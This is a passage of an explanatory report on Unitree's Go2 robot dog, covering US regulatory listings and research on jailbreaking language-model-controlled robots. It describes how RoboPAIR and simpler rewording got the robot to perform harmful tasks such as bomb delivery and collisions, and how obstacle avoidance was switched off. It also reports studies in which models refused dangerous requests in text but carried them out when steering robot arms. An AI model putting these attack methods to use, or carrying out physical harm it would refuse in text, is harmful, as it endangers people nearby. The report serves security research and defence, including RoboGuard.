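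The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the grounds for Unitree's listing. The Defense Department found that the agency in charge of China's state-owned assets indirectly owns part of Unitree, and that Unitree knowingly received state help as a "Little Giant", an official label for promising smaller firms. The published grounds do not mention the tunnel, UniPwn or any other security flaw. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* explains that the listing imposes no immediate sanctions. It bars the department from contracting directly with listed companies from 30 June 2026, and indirectly a year later.

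Members of Congress wanted to go further. The GUARD Act, which Moolenaar and two colleagues introduced on 3 June 2026, would have security agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from adversary countries. Any product they failed to review within a year would go on the Covered List automatically, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Obernolte, McClellan Introduce Legislation to Ban Dangerous Chinese Robots* (2026). The defence bill that the House passed on 22 July contains a different GUARD Act, about the Pentagon's purchases of humanoids, as Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) explains.

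The FCC acted on 28 July 2026, after a group of executive agencies sent it a formal finding of risk. The FCC (2026) defines the new category in its fact sheet as "mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds", which clearly covers robot dogs. Its legal notice lists all such robots "by place of production, not by entity" (FCC, 2026), so the rule applies to robot dogs from Germany or South Korea as much as to those from Hangzhou. The Defense Department can exempt a product it considers safe. Unlike the Pentagon's listing, this decision rests partly on security flaws, since the agencies warned that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer the robots".

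The ban applies to new models. Owners may keep using their robots, and shops may still import and sell any model the FCC has already authorised. The ban doesn't affect purchases or use by the federal government.

Under an earlier FCC rule, the listing would have blocked changes to robots already on the market, including security patches, as Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* explains. The FCC waived that rule the same day, which allows repairs to the kind of flaw that helped justify the ban. The testing company Nemko says the waiver ends on 1 January 2029, so a Go2 bought in 2026 could lose its updates after little more than two years unless the FCC extends the waiver.

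Unitree responded in its prospectus on 31 July, warning investors that future models might not be able to enter the US market but saying its main existing products were still authorised, according to *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026).

The number of published flaws doesn't show that Unitree's robots are less secure than others. Mayoral-Vilches says researchers concentrate on them mainly because they are available and affordable, and IEEE Spectrum expects similar flaws to turn up in other companies' robots. If that is right, the FCC's test is a poor guide to security. A US-built robot dog with the Go2's Bluetooth flaw could still go on sale, while a well-protected foreign one would need an exemption.

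## RoboPAIR and the Go2: making a robot do what it refused

In October 2024, Robey and colleagues showed that rewording harmful orders was enough to make BenBen, the Go2's voice assistant, obey orders it usually refused. This kind of attack, called a jailbreak, doesn't involve taking over the robot's computers, as an intruder does through the Go1's tunnel or a Bluetooth flaw.

### Why chatbot jailbreaks often fail on robots

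RoboPAIR adapts an earlier attack on chatbots called PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. In PAIR, one language model, the attacker, writes a prompt meant to draw harmful text out of a second model, the target. A third model, the judge, scores the reply from 1 (harmless) to 10 (a full jailbreak). The attacker then receives the reply and the score and tries again. Testers have used PAIR on chatbots from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

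PAIR works less well against robots than against chatbots. Robey and colleagues found that its prompts often ask for information, such as a tutorial or a story, which doesn't make a robot move. When the target does write code, the code may call functions that the robot lacks, such as one for detonating a bomb, or ignore a wall in the robot's path. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such attacks, calls this the problem of executability. The attacker has to get past the model's refusal and also obtain valid commands that the robot can carry out.

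The split between text and code can also make a robot less safe. The survey describes attacks in which a model refuses in words but writes the harmful code anyway. The refusal wouldn't stop a Go2, which acts only on the code.

### How RoboPAIR works

RoboPAIR keeps PAIR's loop, gives the attacker and the judge instructions about the robot, and adds a fourth model:

- The attacker writes the prompts. Its instructions include a list of the robot's functions and examples of harmful actions, so it asks for movements that the robot can make.
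- The target is the language model that controls the robot. It replies with text, code or a refusal.
- The judge scores how harmful the reply is and takes into account whether it contains code.
- The syntax checker scores, again from 1 to 10, whether the functions in that code exist on the robot.

GPT-4 fills every role except the target. The loop ends when both scores reach the team's threshold of 10, or after ten rounds. If no prompt reached the threshold, the team used the highest-scoring one.

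The resulting prompts are ordinary sentences. Some other jailbreaks add strings of random-looking characters, which would be hard to read aloud to the robot.

### The test on the Go2

The researchers could only speak to the Go2 and had no access to the model behind BenBen. They had already extracted BenBen's system prompt by questioning the robot, so they used it with OpenAI's models to imitate BenBen offline. They developed the PAIR and RoboPAIR prompts against this imitation, then read them aloud into Unitree's iPhone app.

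The researchers chose seven harmful tasks: delivering a bomb, blocking an emergency exit, searching for weapons, knocking shelves onto a person, entering a forbidden area, spying on people, and colliding with someone. They tried every method five times on each task and counted a success when the robot physically performed the requested action. Two human experts checked the results.

| Method | What the robot heard | Successes out of 35 |
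|---|---|---|
| Direct request | an open order to do the harmful thing | 3 |
| Rewording after a refusal | the same order with fewer details | 34 |
| Fixed template | the order inside a standard text written to override refusals | 31 |
| Composed function calls | code that combines the robot's own functions, inside the template | 35 |
| PAIR | a prompt from the chatbot attack | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | a prompt from the adapted attack | 35 |

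PAIR succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts at entering the forbidden area, spying and colliding with a person, but in only 3 of 20 attempts at the other four tasks. The researchers also ran both attacks with GPT-4 as the target, in case BenBen used a newer model than they thought. PAIR then succeeded 13 times and RoboPAIR again succeeded 35 times.

Composed function calls could also switch off the Go2's obstacle avoidance, so it would walk into whatever was in front of it. RoboPAIR had the same score, 35 out of 35, on two other systems: Nvidia's Dolphins, a self-driving model that only had to write a dangerous driving plan, and a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot with a GPT-4o planner.

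### How much a perfect score proves

In the bomb task, the Go2 walked forward a metre and sat down in the laboratory, with no real bomb and no victim. The experiment measured whether BenBen would obey, and it gives little evidence of how much damage a Go2 could do.

A perfect score also doesn't mean that the attack always works. If the true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 35 successes in a row is *p*³⁵. Setting that chance to 2.5 percent gives the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval:

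*p* = 0.025^(1/35) ≈ 0.90

But the trials were not independent, because five attempts at the same task are similar. If we count only the seven tasks as independent, the lower bound falls to 0.025^(1/7), or about 59 percent. Even at this cautious bound, RoboPAIR would work more often than not on tasks of this kind.

RoboPAIR had a perfect score and clearly beat PAIR, but it beat simple rewording by only one trial, so an attacker hardly needed an algorithm. Its four-trial lead over the fixed template could also be luck, since a gap that large would appear about one time in nine if the two methods were equally good.

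Robey and colleagues draw the same conclusion and go further, calling such robots "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs". They argue that a chatbot's developer can treat instructions for building a bomb as harmful in nearly any conversation, but whether a robot's movement is harmful depends on its surroundings. Walking forward and sitting down is harmless unless the robot is carrying a bomb or somebody is in the way. The order alone isn't enough to determine whether it is safe, and a model that refused every order to walk would be useless.

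This is convincing, but it doesn't fully explain why rewording worked. When BenBen obeyed the second order, the model still had the relevant information, because the first, openly harmful order was in its conversation history.

### The case for publishing

Before publication, the team sent its findings and a draft of the paper to Unitree, Nvidia, Clearpath and leading AI companies. It later thanked the first three for discussing the work.

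Robey and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could help someone cause physical harm, perhaps more so than a chatbot jailbreak would. They give three reasons for publishing anyway. First, the robots of 2024 couldn't carry out harmful plans without detailed prompting in a suitable setting. Second, an attacker would need physical access to the Go2 or the Jackal. Third, researchers have repeatedly used published attacks to build better defences, so it is best to find the weaknesses before robots become more capable.

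The first reason gets weaker as models improve. The third has held up well, because within five months some of the same researchers had published a defence that they tested with RoboPAIR. Another argument for publication, based on the table above, is that keeping the algorithm secret would have protected few owners, since anyone can repeat an order with fewer details.

### Later tests

As far as the team could tell, BenBen used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so the success rates can't show how a Go2 would respond in late 2026.

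The only later evidence from a Go2 is thin. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (December 2025), Huang, Li and colleagues report that the robot refused inappropriate requests in English but accepted equivalent ones in Chinese, responding with role-play and insults. They suspect that the two languages pass through different filters or models. They don't say how many times they tried, and they show only speech, so it's unclear whether switching to Chinese would also produce a dangerous movement. The same month, in their Chaos Communication Congress talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao described using prompt injection to gain root access to a Unitree humanoid.

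Tests on robot arms give a better idea of how newer models behave. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) presented Blindfold, an attack that disguises a harmful goal as a series of ordinary-looking movements. Of 20 harmful instructions tried on an arm controlled by GPT-4o, 18 got past the safety checks, and the arm carried out 12. The arm's built-in safe mode, which limits speed and joint angles, was on throughout.

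The researchers used a toy in place of a person and water in place of a toxic liquid. They also gave the model the positions of the objects, which made the task easier. They counted an attack as successful once it passed the checks, whereas the Pennsylvania team required the robot to move. Their 12 out of 20 is therefore the result to compare with RoboPAIR's 35 out of 35.

An attacker may not need to disguise a dangerous request. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, five dangerous tasks with little or no adversarial wording. One was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73 percent of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 25 percent of the time when writing code to control a simulated arm, the arrangement most like BenBen's. Six of the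 models also steered the grippers on a real arm using camera images, and refused in only 18 percent of 612 trials.

These results suggest that missing information is only part of the problem. In simulation, models steering the arm refused about as often when they were told exactly what the objects were. On the real robot, models complied in 174 burner runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, although the same models raise those dangers when someone asks in text. Sun and colleagues used only one wording per task, so the exact percentages could change, but the drop in refusals from text to movement is large and appears in every model.

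A plausible explanation, from Grover (2026), *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, is that the software running the robot repeatedly prompts the model for the next movement but never prompts it to decide whether to carry out the order. Grover gave GPT-6 Astra control of a small robot arm and three hazardous household orders, such as putting a knife in a toy basket, five times each. The model attempted all 15 and completed four. Grover then showed the same model the opening camera images from each trial and asked whether it would carry out the order. It declined all 15, and it accepted all 15 harmless orders used as a control.

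As a safeguard, robot makers could easily have the model answer a question before the robot's first movement. But Grover tested this on recorded images from three simple tasks, with no one trying to deceive the model. A jailbreak that gets the model to act might also get it to answer yes.

### RoboGuard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, the defence that followed RoboPAIR. RoboGuard is designed to check every plan against safety rules before the robot moves, so safety depends less on the model that takes the orders.

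The robot's operator first writes general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone". While the robot works, it keeps a map of the places and objects around it. A separate language model reads the rules and the map, but not the user's order, and turns the rules into logical constraints for the current scene. For a room with a person and a doorway, these might be:

G ¬goto(person) ∧ G(goto(doorway) → F ¬goto(doorway))

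G means "at all times" and F means "eventually". The first part forbids the robot to go to the person, and the second allows it to enter the doorway only if it later leaves. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against the constraints and blocks any plan that violates them. Since the user's words never reach the model that writes the constraints, a jailbreak can't directly make it drop a rule.

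RoboGuard's decisions depend on the map as well as the rules. In one trial, the researchers told a Jackal to find a person and collide with them. There was nobody on the map at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a constraint and blocked the approach.

In simulation, RoboGuard cut the share of RoboPAIR attacks that led to an unsafe plan from 92.3 to 2.3 percent. The share was 5.2 percent when the attacker could see RoboGuard's workings and adapt to them. In a test of 35 harmful orders on a real Jackal robot, every attack succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. The robot could still do all ten safe tasks the researchers tried.

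Two groups have since tested RoboGuard against their own systems, with less favourable results. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) used a broad set of robot commands. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) used the 70 harmful behaviours from RoboGuard's benchmark and 97 longer instructions, most of which combined a harmless task with a harmful one.

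| Test | Harmful orders that got through | Effect on legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues, real Jackal | 0 of 35 | 0 of 10 blocked |
| Obi and colleagues | 39 of 100 | 21 of 83 blocked |
| Taheri and colleagues, RoboGuard's benchmark | 4 of 70 | none included |
| Taheri and colleagues, longer instructions | 9 of 97 | 16 of 97 instructions handled correctly |

Both groups were promoting a rival system, so they had an interest in RoboGuard doing badly. The tasks also differed. RoboGuard's designers tested it on a robot that drives around and inspects things, while the 39 harmful orders that got through came from a command set that also covered handling objects and assisting people. When outsiders tested RoboGuard on its own benchmark, it did nearly as well as in its designers' tests.

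RoboGuard probably does interfere with ordinary tasks. Ten safe tasks are too few to rule this out, because even if RoboGuard wrongly blocked 30 percent of safe tasks, it would have a small but reasonable chance of allowing all ten. The rate of 21 in 83, or 25 percent, is compatible with that. RoboGuard also evaluates a plan as a whole, so it can't remove the harmful part of an order and let the robot do the rest. This helps explain the low score on the longer instructions.

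RoboGuard's main weakness is the language model that writes the constraints. The program that checks the plan enforces whatever constraints it receives, including wrong ones. Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that got through in their tests to a wrong constraint. In one case, an order to the robot would have left an oven running with its door open, and the model wrote a constraint that forbade switching the oven off.

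RoboGuard also can't protect a person missing from the map, whether because of a sensor error or an attacker who has deceived the sensors. Its logic describes sequences of actions and is poorly suited to dangers that depend on continuous motion, such as moving too fast. And it can't stop an intruder with root access, who doesn't need the language model to control the robot.

Moving RoboGuard from the Jackal to a Go2 would take further work. The Jackal's planner sends the robot to named places on a map, which the constraints can allow or forbid. BenBen's walking function takes a distance, so RoboGuard would first have to determine where each move would take the robot and what is there.
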